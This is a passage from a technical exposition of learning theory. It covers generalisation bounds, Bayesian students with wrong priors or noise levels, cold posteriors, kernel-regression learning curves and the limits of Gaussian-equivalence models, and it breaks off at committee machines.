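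Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, removed the logarithm. They measure only the information about the coins contained in the student's mistakes on the 2m examples. Their student shuffles the training set, splits it into five parts, trains a base student on each part and takes a majority vote. If the vote is wrong on an example from one part, at least two of the four base students trained on other parts must be wrong too. Those four are independent given the shuffling, so the probability of this is of the order of the square of one base student's error rate. The information then stays of order d, and the error bound is of order d/m for every realizable data distribution, but the constants are large. If the base students have an error of d divided by their number of examples, the bound drops below 100% only after almost 29,000 examples per unit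 of VC dimension.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds also involve a prior, but no teacher has to come from it. The student fixes a distribution P over rules before seeing the data and may then choose any other distribution Q. Suppose Q contains only rules without training errors, and let g be the average error of a rule drawn from Q. A standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets,

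−ln(1 − g) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. If Q is the posterior for noiseless labels, the divergence is −ln Z, so the free energy appears here as well.

For the threshold teacher with 1,000 examples, the free energy averages 6.5 nats. With δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes bound is about 1.4%, whereas the Gibbs student's average error is 0.067% and the main inequality gives 0.072%. The PAC-Bayes bound is about twenty times as large as either figure, but it holds for any data distribution, even if P was a poor guess, and it applies to 95% of individual training sets instead of an average.

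### The premise behind the Bayesian bounds

The Bayesian bounds are stronger because they assume that the teacher is drawn from the student's own prior and that the labels follow the student's noise model. Under these assumptions, the probability p that the student calculates from its prior is the actual frequency with which the label is 1. Without them, the Gibbs student's error need not be 2p(1 − p), the expression from which the main inequality is derived. The assumptions also make the Bayes-optimal student at least as good on average as any other, so the d/m guarantee of the one-inclusion graph applies to it too. Bounds that use hypothesis information or PAC-Bayes do not need these assumptions.

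Assuming a prior over teachers also lets a bound reflect structure in the data. Jeon and Van Roy compare two problems with the same inputs, one where the label depends on a single input component and one where it depends on all of them. VC theory gives the same bound for both if the student uses the same class of rules, although the first should be easier to learn. A prior that favours rules with few relevant components can account for the difference.

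A Bayesian bound gives a guarantee for each particular teacher only if it holds for every prior. Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk*, describe learning as a game in which one player picks a data distribution and the other picks a learning algorithm. If the loss is bounded and the set of possible data distributions is compact, meaning roughly that finitely many of them approximate all the others, the lowest worst-case excess risk equals the minimum excess risk under the hardest prior. A bound that holds for every prior then implies that a single randomised algorithm achieves it for every teacher, though the theorem doesn't show how to construct that algorithm. For classes of VC dimension d, this gives an excess error of order d ln(m)/m, and the three researchers conjecture that their method can also remove the logarithm.

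## Students whose assumptions are wrong

A Bayes-optimal student has the lowest average error only if teachers come from its own prior and labels are wrong at the rate it assumes. In practice, a student has to guess both. Under log loss, a wrong prior adds at most a fixed amount to the total expected loss, while a wrong noise level adds to it with every label.

### The price of a wrong prior

Suppose the theorist draws teachers from a distribution Q, while the student uses the prior P and the right noise model. The student's total log loss on m labels is −ln Z_P, where Z_P is the probability it gives the whole list of labels in advance. A matched student, whose prior is Q, has a total loss of −ln Z_Q. The average difference, E ln(Z_Q/Z_P), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two students' distributions over lists of labels.

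To bound it, consider the teacher and the labels together. Given the teacher, both students assign the same probabilities to the labels, so the joint distributions differ only through the priors, and their divergence is KL(Q‖P). We can also split this divergence with the labels first and the teacher second, which gives

KL(Q‖P) = extra log loss so far + E KL(true posterior ‖ student's posterior).

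Neither term on the right can be negative, so the extra loss never exceeds KL(Q‖P), however many examples the student sees.

Suppose the student's prior for the threshold teacher is uniform on [0, 1], but the true cut is uniform on [0, 0.1]. The true density is ten times the assumed one wherever the cut can lie, so the penalty is at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits over all examples. With uniform inputs, the first label accounts for 1.1 bits of the penalty, and all labels after the 100th together add less than 0.1 bits.

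If we swap the two priors, the divergence is infinite. A student whose prior covers only [0, 0.1] assigns probability zero to a label of 0 at x = 0.5. If that label appears, the student's log loss is infinite and its posterior has no candidates left. A prior that is too wide is therefore much safer than one that is too narrow.

When a student makes a wrong assumption about each of a model's N weights, the penalty grows with N and does not disappear in the thermodynamic limit. For Gaussian weights, the penalty is at most 0.81 nats per weight if the student assumes a quarter of the true variance, and at most 0.32 if it assumes four times the true variance.

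Haussler and colleagues turn this into a bound on mistakes for noiseless labels. The majority vote errs only when the true label had a probability of at most ½, which costs at least one bit of log loss. Let H be the entropy of the labels under Q, in bits. The expected number of mistakes over all predictions is then at most

H + KL(Q‖P) for the vote, and 0.69 · [H + KL(Q‖P)] for the Gibbs student.

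If each of a binary perceptron's 1,000 weights is +1 with probability ½, but the student's prior makes that probability 0.9, the divergence is 737 bits. The vote then makes at most 1,737 mistakes and the Gibbs student at most 1,204. For a student with the correct prior, the bound is 500.

These bounds are useless for extreme priors, because a tiny probability for the true rule makes the divergence so large that the bound on mistakes exceeds the number of predictions. Haussler and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't involve Q. It requires the student's prior to give every possible version space a positive probability. For a class of VC dimension d and m examples, with m much larger than d, the Gibbs student's error is at most about (d/m) ln(m/d), whatever the teacher and the input distribution, and the vote's is at most twice that. With d = 1,000 and m = 100,000, the Gibbs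 student's bound is 4.6%, compared with 2% for a matched one. The second bound covers every student that picks a rule consistent with all its examples, so it is the same for a slightly wrong prior as for a terrible one.

### Wrong noise levels

If the noise model is also wrong, each label adds the divergence κ between the true noise and the assumed noise, and the bound on the extra log loss becomes KL(Q‖P) + mκ. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. A student that assumes one in a hundred loses an extra 0.21 bits per label, and one that assumes three in ten loses an extra 0.17 bits. These losses continue even after the student has identified the teacher. A student that assumes no noise has infinite log loss, because the first contradiction in the data empties its version space.

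Under zero-one loss, a student that has found the teacher predicts the same labels whatever label error rate ε below ½ it assumes. The assumed rate matters while the student is still learning, because it sets the temperature 1/ln[(1 − ε)/ε] at which the student weighs its training mistakes. If one label in ten is wrong, the correct temperature is 0.46. A student that assumes one in a hundred uses 0.22 and gives every wrong label too much influence.

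Copelli (1997) found that misjudging the noise can destroy part or all of a multilayer network's ability to generalise when it learns a realizable rule from a stream of noisy examples. The tolerance for such errors depended on the network's size and architecture when the noise acted on the weights, but did not depend on size when the noise acted on the outputs.

### What remains of the Nishimori identity

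Under the Nishimori identity, a matched student's teacher is interchangeable with a sample from the posterior. Physicists call the parameter values where the identity holds the Nishimori line. *The Nishimori line and Bayesian Statistics* describes this line in statistical terms as where the assumed model matches the one that generated the data.

Off the Nishimori line, where the student's assumptions are wrong, posterior samples are still interchangeable with one another because they are independent draws from the same distribution, but the teacher is no longer interchangeable with them. The overlap between two samples then generally differs from a sample's overlap with the teacher, so a student can't measure its accuracy by comparing its own samples.

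The identity also fixes the training error of a matched Gibbs student. The teacher itself disagrees with a fraction ε of the training labels, so the student's sampled rule must, on average, disagree with the same fraction at every load. With squared loss, the average training error is σ². A wrong noise level removes this constraint, and the linear teacher shows the result. At α = 1, with a true noise variance of 0.1:

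| Noise variance the student assumes | Excess error it expects | Actual excess error | Training error of a posterior sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.502 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.464 | 0.598 |

The student that assumes too little noise underestimates its excess error by a factor of five. A sample from its posterior fits the training labels closely but has a squared error of 0.70 on new labels, nearly fifty times its training error. Assuming too much noise makes the student overestimate its error and also worsens its predictions.

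In an extreme case, a student's samples agree with one another but carry no information about the truth. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2026) call this an overconfident phase in *Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model*. In their model, the student infers an arrangement of spins on a lattice from noisy measurements of whether neighbouring spins agree. The overconfident phase appears if the student underestimates the measurement noise, or if its prior assumes too low a temperature and so leads it to expect neighbours to agree more often than they do. Simulations confirmed both cases on cubic lattices with up to ten spins a side, but found no overconfident phase on a two-dimensional lattice.

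Sun and colleagues also prove that where the matched student can't reconstruct the spins over long distances, a student with the wrong model can't either. The samples always agree when reconstruction succeeds, but they can also agree when it fails. The mismatch is avoidable, at least in this model, because the average squared measurement gives the temperature. Each noiseless measurement squares to 1, so this average is 1 plus the noise variance.

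### Is temperature 1 still the best?

A student could try to compensate for a doubtful prior by changing the temperature. Hansen's *Bayesian averaging is well-temperated* (1999) considers students that start from a uniform prior and raise the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature. Ordinary Bayesian averaging has β = 1, and letting β go to infinity gives maximum likelihood, which uses only the best-fitting parameter value.

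The first of Hansen's two problems is to learn the mean of a Gaussian whose variance is known. After m examples, the student's excess log loss in nats is

½ ln(1 + 1/(βm)) + ½ (1 + 1/m)/(1 + 1/(βm)) − ½.

The excess prediction error is smallest at β = 1 for every m and every true mean, so no other temperature does better on average under any distribution of teachers. With one example, the excess is 0.347 at β = 1, 0.383 at β = ½ and 0.5 for maximum likelihood. A higher temperature widens the predictive distribution, which makes it less sensitive to the particular training set but also biases it, and β = 1 balances the two effects exactly.

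Hansen's other problem covers any smooth model with d parameters and a large training set of m examples. The same formula holds, multiplied by d, and β = 1 is again best for every teacher. But the gain is small when m is large, because the leading term of the formula is d/(2m) at any fixed temperature. Bayesian averaging beats maximum likelihood by only about d/(4m²). With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, that is 0.00000025 nats out of 0.005.

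Both problems assume that the model contains the teacher and that the student has the right noise model. They are also special because the error is the same for every teacher. Hansen warns that a wrong prior can in general lead to "arbitrary large learning catastrophes".

### Teachers outside the student's class

Suppose the teacher is linear and noiseless but uses 1.1N inputs, of which the student sees only N, so the teacher is unrealizable. The hidden inputs contribute a random amount with variance 0.1 to each label, so the table for the linear teacher applies unchanged. The student's assumed noise variance is a training temperature. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the excess error from 0.502 to 0.270, even though the labels contain no noise. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* had reported a similar drop for unrealizable rules. Training at a low temperature pushes the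 student to reproduce details of the labels that its class can't express, which distorts the part it could have learned.

In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre finds the same equivalence for students with binary weights. Training on a teacher with more units than the student amounts to training on data corrupted by Gaussian noise. For the perceptron, the error can still drop suddenly when this effective noise is low, but no longer to the lowest error the student could reach.

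A practitioner doesn't know how large the effective noise is. One common method is to maximise the evidence Z, which means choosing the penalty and noise level that make the training labels most probable. *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule* (Marion and Saad, 1994) tests this method on a linear student. Each input comes from one of two Gaussian distributions, and the teacher uses a different linear rule for each. If the distributions have the same variance, the student can't tell from an input which rule applies, so the choice of rule acts as noise around a linear average. Maximising the evidence then still gives the settings with the lowest prediction error. If the variances differ, the size of the input indicates which rule applies, and the teacher is non-linear.

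In the non-linear case, maximising the evidence no longer gives the best settings. The evidence measures how well the student's model explains the data, and when no version of the model is true, the one that explains the data best need not predict best. The loss was small, at most a few percent even for fairly strong non-linearity, and ordinary label noise reduced it further by outweighing the non-linear part. Marion and Saad also found that if one of the two settings is badly wrong, maximising the evidence over the other can mislead even when the teacher is linear.

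In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, Sollich studied much richer students, whose prior over functions is a Gaussian process. Under this prior, the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, and therefore how smooth the functions are. Sollich gave the teacher and the student different covariance functions and noise levels, and derived approximate learning curves that agreed with simulations.

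When each input consists of K random signs and K is large, the student learns in stages. It learns the linear part of the function from about K examples, the part that depends on pairs of signs from about K², and so on. Between stages, the error levels off at values that depend only on the teacher. During each stage, the parts not yet learned act as noise. If the student assumes too little noise, its error can rise to a peak and fall again within a stage, as the error of least squares does at α = 1, and this can happen in any number of stages. In simulations with ten signs, the error had up to three peaks.

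With inputs on an interval, the wrong smoothness can change how fast the error falls. Take a teacher whose functions are differentiable once, and a student with the right noise level:

| Functions the student assumes | Error for large m |
|---|---|
| Rough, not differentiable | falls as 1/m^½ |
| Differentiable once (matched) | falls as 1/m^¾ |
| Differentiable infinitely often | falls only logarithmically |

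Assuming too much smoothness is far more harmful here than assuming too little. The infinitely smooth student gives rough functions so little prior probability that it needs vast amounts of data to move towards them, though it doesn't rule out the teacher. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a follow-up in which Sollich set the smoothness scale and the noise level during learning by maximizing the evidence. The peaks for inputs with ±1 components disappeared, and the error fell steadily.

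### Many separated solutions

For a matched student, the overlap between the teacher and a posterior sample is self-averaging. By the Nishimori identity, the overlap between two posterior samples has the same distribution, so nearly all pairs of samples have the same overlap. This justifies replica symmetry, which assumes a single overlap q.

A mismatched student has no such guarantee. Its posterior can break up into many clusters of solutions, separated by large barriers of poorly fitting students. Two samples from the same cluster then have a larger overlap than two from different clusters, which physicists call replica-symmetry breaking. In the simplest form, one-step breaking, two numbers replace q, one for pairs within a cluster and one for pairs in different clusters. Further steps divide the clusters into subclusters. When the symmetry breaks, the symmetric formulas are wrong. For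 binary weights the error is sometimes obvious, because the formulas can give a negative entropy, which would mean fewer than one student. Training that changes the weights gradually also becomes slow and depends on where it starts, because it rarely crosses a barrier. This happens in the spin-glass phases of unrealizable rules.

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* describes the ways learning can fail in an associative memory, a network that stores patterns. The teacher has one hidden pattern of N signs and generates noisy examples of it at some temperature. The student must infer the pattern without knowing that temperature, and it needs the fewest examples when it assumes the right one. If the temperature it assumes is much too low, it settles on a single noisy example when it has few examples and on a spurious pattern when it has more, and neither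 overlaps with the teacher's pattern.

Assuming too high a temperature is a less serious mistake. The energy of these networks depends on groups of p signs, and the theory has a simple solution when p is very large. In that case, with twice the minimum number of examples, the posterior still concentrates on the teacher's pattern if the student overestimates the temperature by a factor of up to 3.4.

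A student can also assume the wrong p. If the teacher's energy depends on pairs of signs and the student assumes groups of four, the student needs a number of examples proportional to N² instead of N, but it avoids the spin-glass phase at ordinary noise levels. With around N³ examples, it can recover the pattern when the teacher's temperature grows as √N. In this regime, the transition in simulations didn't match the replica-symmetric prediction, which suggests replica symmetry breaking.

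The same study considers students built without knowledge of the teacher's size. The students are restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that use a layer of hidden units to learn a distribution over their inputs. If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, the number that align with the teacher's patterns equals the teacher's total, and the rest freeze in disordered states.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

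Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the posterior is raised to the power 1/T with T below 1, which concentrates it on the weights that fit best. For a matched student with an exact posterior, T = 1 is optimal on average. If lowering T helps on average, then the prior, the noise model or the calculation of the posterior must be wrong, and researchers have proposed all three explanations.

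The noise model is plausibly wrong because curators filter and clean image datasets, which may leave fewer wrong labels than the model predicts. Suppose a student assumes that one label in ten is wrong when the true rate is one in a hundred. The correct likelihood is then the student's likelihood at T = 0.48, so cooling to that temperature corrects the assumption.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the prior with the method of calculation. They trained networks on three image datasets with four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) because earlier work had linked it to the cold posterior effect.

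The effect depended strongly on the method of approximating the posterior and hardly at all on the prior family. It was strong for mean-field variational inference, which treats all weights as independent Gaussians, and varied for another Gaussian approximation. It was weak for methods that train several networks and push them apart, although somewhat stronger when they pushed apart the networks' outputs instead of their weights. One possible reason, which Cheng and colleagues cite from other 2026 work, is that the mean-field method can overestimate the variance of its predictions, which cooling partly corrects.

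The experiment doesn't rule out the prior as a cause. Cheng and colleagues tested only simple families of priors, each with fixed settings. An earlier study that used slower, more accurate sampling found that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the effect. The two findings are compatible if a crude approximation hides the prior's influence.

The effect of tempering also depends on the amount of data. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictions under several conditions, including a large sample. This agrees with the expansion of Hansen's formula. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where the sample is small at first and the network must choose actions while still uncertain. Lower temperatures also went with better performance there, on a set of small video games.

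## Structured inputs and real data

Most of the teachers so far have labelled independent Gaussian inputs. In photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and most settings of the pixels would look like noise. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates for two standard collections of small images. The handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels each but seem to lie near a curved surface of only about 14 dimensions. The photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR10 have 3,072 numbers each and seem to lie near a surface of about 35 dimensions. The labels differ too, since the rule for labelling a photograph "cat" does not come from a distribution over random weights.

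A learning curve for Gaussian inputs could therefore be exactly right and still useless in practice. Researchers have responded by giving the inputs a more realistic structure, or by measuring the structure of actual images, and then comparing the predicted curve with experiments.

### Kernel regression with a random teacher

Kernel regression is the linear model applied to many fixed functions of the input, called features, instead of to the input itself. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the student predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and the training inputs. It chooses the function f that minimises

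Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel. The result is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with covariance function K and noise variance λ, so this is the student that Sollich studied with mismatched priors.

The kernel splits into a sum over modes:

K(x, x′) = Σ_k η_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x′).

The eigenfunctions φ_k are orthonormal over the input distribution. The eigenvalue η_k is the variance the student's prior gives to mode k. The target is a sum of the same functions, f*(x) = Σ_k a_k φ_k(x), and a_k² is its power in mode k. A random teacher has coefficients a_k drawn from some distribution.

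Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average error in two approximate ways, by adding examples one at a time and with the replica method, and both gave the same result. With label noise of variance σ², the formula in Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, is

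error = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_k (κ²a_k² + σ²mη_k²)/(κ + mη_k)²,

with κ = λ + Σ_k κη_k/(κ + mη_k) and γ = Σ_k mη_k²/(κ + mη_k)².

If the student is matched, a_k² equals η_k on average and λ = σ². The error then reduces to κ − σ², so κ is the noise plus the student's remaining uncertainty, as in the formula for the linear teacher. In general κ acts as an effective penalty, which is larger than λ because the modes the student has not yet learned add to it. Even a student with λ = 0 therefore has a penalty, and Canatar and colleagues calculate that it is larger for deep networks than for shallow ones early in learning.

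In the sum, a fraction (κ/(κ + mη_k))² of each mode's original power remains as error. The student has learned a mode once mη_k is well above κ, so it learns the modes with the largest eigenvalues first, which Canatar and colleagues call spectral bias. For inputs on a high-dimensional sphere and a kernel that depends only on the angle between them, this bias leads to learning in stages, as Sollich had found for inputs made of random signs.

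Now suppose that a_k² falls as k^(−a) and η_k as k^(−b). Without noise or a penalty, Bordelon and colleagues find that for large m

error ∝ m^(−min(a − 1, 2b)).

The student learns a number of modes roughly proportional to m. The exponent a − 1 comes from the power in all later modes, and 2b comes from the remaining errors in the learned modes.

For a = 1.5 and b = 2, the exponent is ½. Solving the equations gives a boundary between learned and unlearned modes at about k = 0.64m. The error is 5% of its starting value after 1,000 examples and 2.5% after 4,000. A fixed penalty λ eventually divides the exponent by b, reducing it to ¼, so halving the error then takes 16 times as many examples instead of four.

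### Why some tasks are easier for a kernel

To test the formula on real images, Bordelon and colleagues treated 8,000 MNIST digits as the entire input distribution, with equal probability for each. The eigenfunctions then become eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between the images, which can be computed numerically. Their kernel was the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network. In a very wide network, gradient descent hardly changes any single weight, and training with squared loss becomes equivalent to regression with this kernel and λ = 0. The predicted curve matched the results of both kernel regression on the digits and a trained network.

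Canatar and colleagues compared two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both, but the error fell much faster for 0s and 1s because their labels had more of their power in the first few modes. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different distributions of power. Canatar and colleagues call this property task-model alignment and measure it by the share of the target's power in the first k modes. If one target has a larger share than another at every k, its error, as a fraction of the starting error, is lower for any number of examples.

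These comparisons involve no parameters fitted to the measured curve. But the calculation uses the labels of all the images, including those the student never sees, so it is better at explaining why a task was easy than at predicting how many examples a new task will need.

This formula also applies to the labels of real images, which don't come from a random teacher, because it depends on the target only through a_k². It gives the same curve for the digit labels as for random teachers with the same power in each mode. Bordelon and colleagues point out that the independence of each mode's error from the target's other modes results from their approximation and may not hold exactly.

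### Exponents measured on images

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) first trained kernel students to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR10. They tried both regression and classification with Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and averaged over 400 runs. The error fell roughly as m^(−0.4) for MNIST and m^(−0.1) for CIFAR10, and neither the kernel nor the type of task made much difference.

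Neither exponent matches the usual guarantees. If we know only that a target in d dimensions has no jumps and a limited slope, the best guaranteed exponent is 1/d. At that rate, halving the error on images with 784 pixels would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. A much stronger assumption, that the target has a finite norm ‖f‖ under the kernel, guarantees an exponent of ½.

Spigler and colleagues therefore studied a teacher between these extremes, a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. The kernels of teacher and student have Fourier transforms that fall at high frequency with exponents α_T and α_S, and the error falls with exponent

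β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d.

This is the power-law formula with a = α_T/d and b = α_S/d, because the number of modes up to a given frequency grows as the d-th power of that frequency. The proof requires training inputs on a regular grid. In simulations with random points on spheres, the measured exponents approached the predicted values as the data set grew.

If the student doesn't limit β, the teacher's functions have about βd/2 derivatives. With β = 0.4 in 784 dimensions, the MNIST labels would be about 157 times differentiable, which is hard to believe. Spigler and colleagues measured how fast the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour shrinks as the data set grows. It shrinks as it would in about 15 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR10. With these dimensions, the estimated number of derivatives falls to about 3 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR10.

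Images are not uniformly spread over a grid, so the paper uses a more general rule that the error is roughly the target's power in all modes after the m-th. The eigenvectors of the similarity table and the actual labels give exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR10, compared with the measured 0.4 and 0.1. The exponents are close, but even a small difference can greatly change the amount of data needed. Halving the error on CIFAR10 takes about 1,000 times as many examples if the exponent is 0.1, and about 20,000 times as many if it is 0.07.

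### The hidden manifold model

Goldt and colleagues build the low-dimensional surface into the model. To generate an input, they draw D independent Gaussian numbers, the latent coordinates, and mix them linearly into N numbers with a fixed matrix. They then apply a non-linear function to each of these N numbers, which bends the flat D-dimensional surface into a curved one. The teacher is a random two-layer network that labels an input from its latent coordinates. The student, also a two-layer network, receives only the N-dimensional input.

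The components of such an input are correlated and not Gaussian, but the student's hidden units respond only to weighted sums of them. For large N and D, these sums become Gaussian and have simple correlations with the teacher's sums. Goldt and colleagues call this the Gaussian Equivalence Property. The non-linear function f affects the result only through the averages of f(u), uf(u) and f(u)² over a standard Gaussian u. For instance, if f is the sign function, each input component behaves like 0.80u plus independent noise of variance 0.36.

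The property requires the student's weights to be balanced, meaning that they don't line up too closely with the mixing matrix or with products of its entries. Goldt and colleagues checked it by calculating averages of products of up to four sums, and left a complete proof to later work. They used it to derive equations for the student's error during training when it sees each example once. With N = 10,000 and D = 100, a single simulated run followed the equations closely. The final error rises with the latent dimension D, because the student has to recover the latent coordinates from the inputs.

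The comparison with images is more qualitative. In the model, students with many hidden units first reach the error of a student with a single unit, plateau there for a while, and then improve as different units specialise. Networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 show the same pattern. Gaussian inputs also produce this plateau, so the plateau doesn't show that the structure of the inputs matters.

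In a different experiment, Goldt and colleagues trained 100 networks for one pass through CIFAR10 and counted how many of them classified each image correctly. Many images were classified correctly by all the networks, and many by none. Such easy and hard examples also appeared with inputs from the hidden manifold, but not with Gaussian inputs labeled by a teacher. Shuffling the labels removed them from both the real and the artificial data, so they depend on the relation between inputs and labels as well as on the inputs.

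### Real data sets as Gaussian models

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) extended the equivalence to features of almost any kind. The teacher labels an input from one list of features, u, and the student learns from another, v. The features can be the pixels, random functions of them, or the last hidden layer of a trained network. The model replaces u and v with jointly Gaussian vectors that have the same covariances. For this model, Loureiro and colleagues prove exact formulas for the training and test errors in the thermodynamic limit, for any convex loss and penalty. As a special case, the theorem confirms the kernel formula for Gaussian features.

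The first test of the model used artificial images. A generative network trained on CIFAR10 turned 100 random numbers into a realistic image, and a network trained on real photographs labelled the images. The student fitted a logistic regression to features taken from a third network at several stages of its training. The theory matched the error curves at all of these stages. It also reproduced the unexpected result that features from the untrained network gave a lower error than features from early in training.

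For real images, Loureiro and colleagues estimated the covariances from the full data set of 70,000 images. A real data set has labels but no teacher, and many different teachers would produce the same labels. They prove that, for regression with squared loss, every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels leads to the same predicted curve, because the formulas depend on the teacher only through the average squared label and the average product of the label with each student feature.

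The predicted squared errors agreed well with experiments on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, including at the double-descent peak. The predicted and measured errors start to differ when the training set approaches the size of the whole data set. The student in the model can then recover the teacher exactly, so its error goes to zero, while the error on real test images does not.

On Fashion-MNIST, the same method predicted the squared error correctly but not the share of misclassified images. It also failed for logistic regression on real CIFAR10 photographs, with animals as one class and everything else as the other, although it had worked for the generated images. The distribution of the student's output on real photographs differed from a Gaussian, especially in the tails.

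### Where the Gaussian replacement fails

Ridge regression solves linear equations whose coefficients are averages of products of two features, or of a feature and a label. Its squared error depends on the same kind of average, so it depends only on covariances, which behave much the same for a wide range of distributions in high dimensions. A misclassification rate depends on the probability that the output falls on one side of zero, which covariances alone don't determine.

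Universality means that many input distributions give the same learning curve as Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the cases where universality has been proved. Early theorems covered features with independent components. Later ones cover some models of wide networks, mixtures of Gaussians with random labels, ridge regression with kernels on a sphere, and random features when the number of examples, the number of features and the input dimension grow in proportion.

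Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three properties that the literature calls universality. The error can be the same as with Gaussian inputs, the student's output on a new input can be Gaussian, or the trained weights can be Gaussian. They point out that some general proofs assume the output is Gaussian. This is plausible if the output is a sum of many small contributions, but a student's weights can line up with special structure in the data, so that a few contributions dominate.

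According to their analysis, the student's output on a new input x is approximately x·μ plus independent Gaussian noise, where μ is the average of the trained weights over training sets. The output is therefore Gaussian only if x·μ is. This result relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, which they checked by simulation. In one test, a linear teacher labelled 50 examples, each with 30 independent inputs drawn from two-peaked distributions. Replacing these with Gaussian inputs gave the right error for a student trained with squared loss, even though its output wasn't Gaussian, but the wrong error when the loss also included the absolute error.

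Wen and colleagues found that the Gaussian theory can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. Their student fits a linear rule to random non-linear features, and the numbers of features and examples both grow as the square of the input dimension d. They compared two teachers for which the theory predicts identical errors. One is a random cubic polynomial in all the inputs, and the other depends on the inputs only through their projection on a single direction. With d = 50 and 1,250 examples, the theory's predictions were accurate for the random polynomial with every loss they tried. For the single-direction teacher, they were accurate only when both training and testing used squared loss.

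The reason is that the student's output then contains a term (z² − 1)/√2, where z is the Gaussian projection on the teacher's direction. This term has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is positive only 32% of the time. Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping a few such terms as they are and treating the rest of the features as Gaussian, and they prove that the corrected theory gives the right errors.

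A random polynomial spreads its power over many directions, so no single non-Gaussian term stands out. The Gaussian theory works here because the teacher is random in this sense, and it may fail for a real rule that depends on a few properties of the input.

Some researchers have adapted tensor networks from quantum physics for machine learning. These models have a different form of universality, in which the model's output is a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Universality and Its Breakdown in Tensor-Network Machine Learning* (2026) finds that this universality can hold for models that read out a local quantity and fail for those that read out a global one.

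All these students except Goldt and colleagues' train only a linear rule on fixed features, or behave as if they did. Canatar and colleagues compared the kernel formula with a real network that had 50,000 hidden units and 25-dimensional inputs. The network matched the formula up to a certain number of examples, then deviated because its width was finite. A network whose hidden layers learn new features during training needs a different theory.

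### Judging a network by its weights

Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs argue in *SETOL* that statistical mechanics has offered only qualitative analogies for large modern networks. They try to go further by using the trained weights as input to the theory. Earlier work had found that in well-trained networks the largest eigenvalues of a layer's correlation matrix (its weight matrix multiplied by its transpose) follow a power law. The exponent tracked differences in test accuracy between published models, with values near 2 for the best layers. It can be calculated without training or test data, which is useful for anyone who downloads a model without its data.

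*SETOL* derives such measures from the teacher-student perceptron. A layer's weight matrix replaces the weight vector, and a matrix of overlaps replaces R. The theory treats the trained layer as the teacher and averages over random student matrices that resemble it. For large matrices, this average depends only on the trained layer's eigenvalues. It estimates the layer's quality, meaning its contribution to the network's accuracy on new data.

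The derivation uses the annealed approximation at high temperature and treats each layer separately. It assumes that what the layer has learned lies in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. It also assumes that these eigenvalues satisfy a condition that Martin and Hinrichs compare to one step of the renormalization group, a method physicists use to average out fine detail.

They tested these assumptions on a small three-layer network and report excellent agreement. They also deliberately trained the network badly, for example by overloading one layer, to see how the measures responded. In large pretrained networks, the new condition on the eigenvalues agreed well with the older power-law exponent. However, both are computed from the same weights, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about accuracy. The evidence for a connection with accuracy still comes mainly from the earlier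 comparisons between published models. Because the trained layer is its own teacher, the average measures how well students reproduce that layer, and can't by itself show whether the layer learned the right rule.

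## Teachers with hidden layers

A perceptron teacher has one weight vector, and a student can approximate it by adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label. A teacher with a hidden layer has one weight vector for each hidden unit, and every label depends on all of them. With d inputs and k hidden units, the hidden layer has N = kd weights. To predict well, the student must eventually separate the contributions of the different units to the labels, and a small training set doesn't contain the information needed to do this.

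### Committee machines

The simplest teacher with a hidden layer is the committee machine, which has k perceptrons as hidden units and labels each input by their majority vote. The single overlap R becomes a table with one entry for each pair of a student unit and a teacher unit. Physicists calculated the committee machine's learning curves in the early 1990s, assuming that k stays much smaller than the input dimension d.

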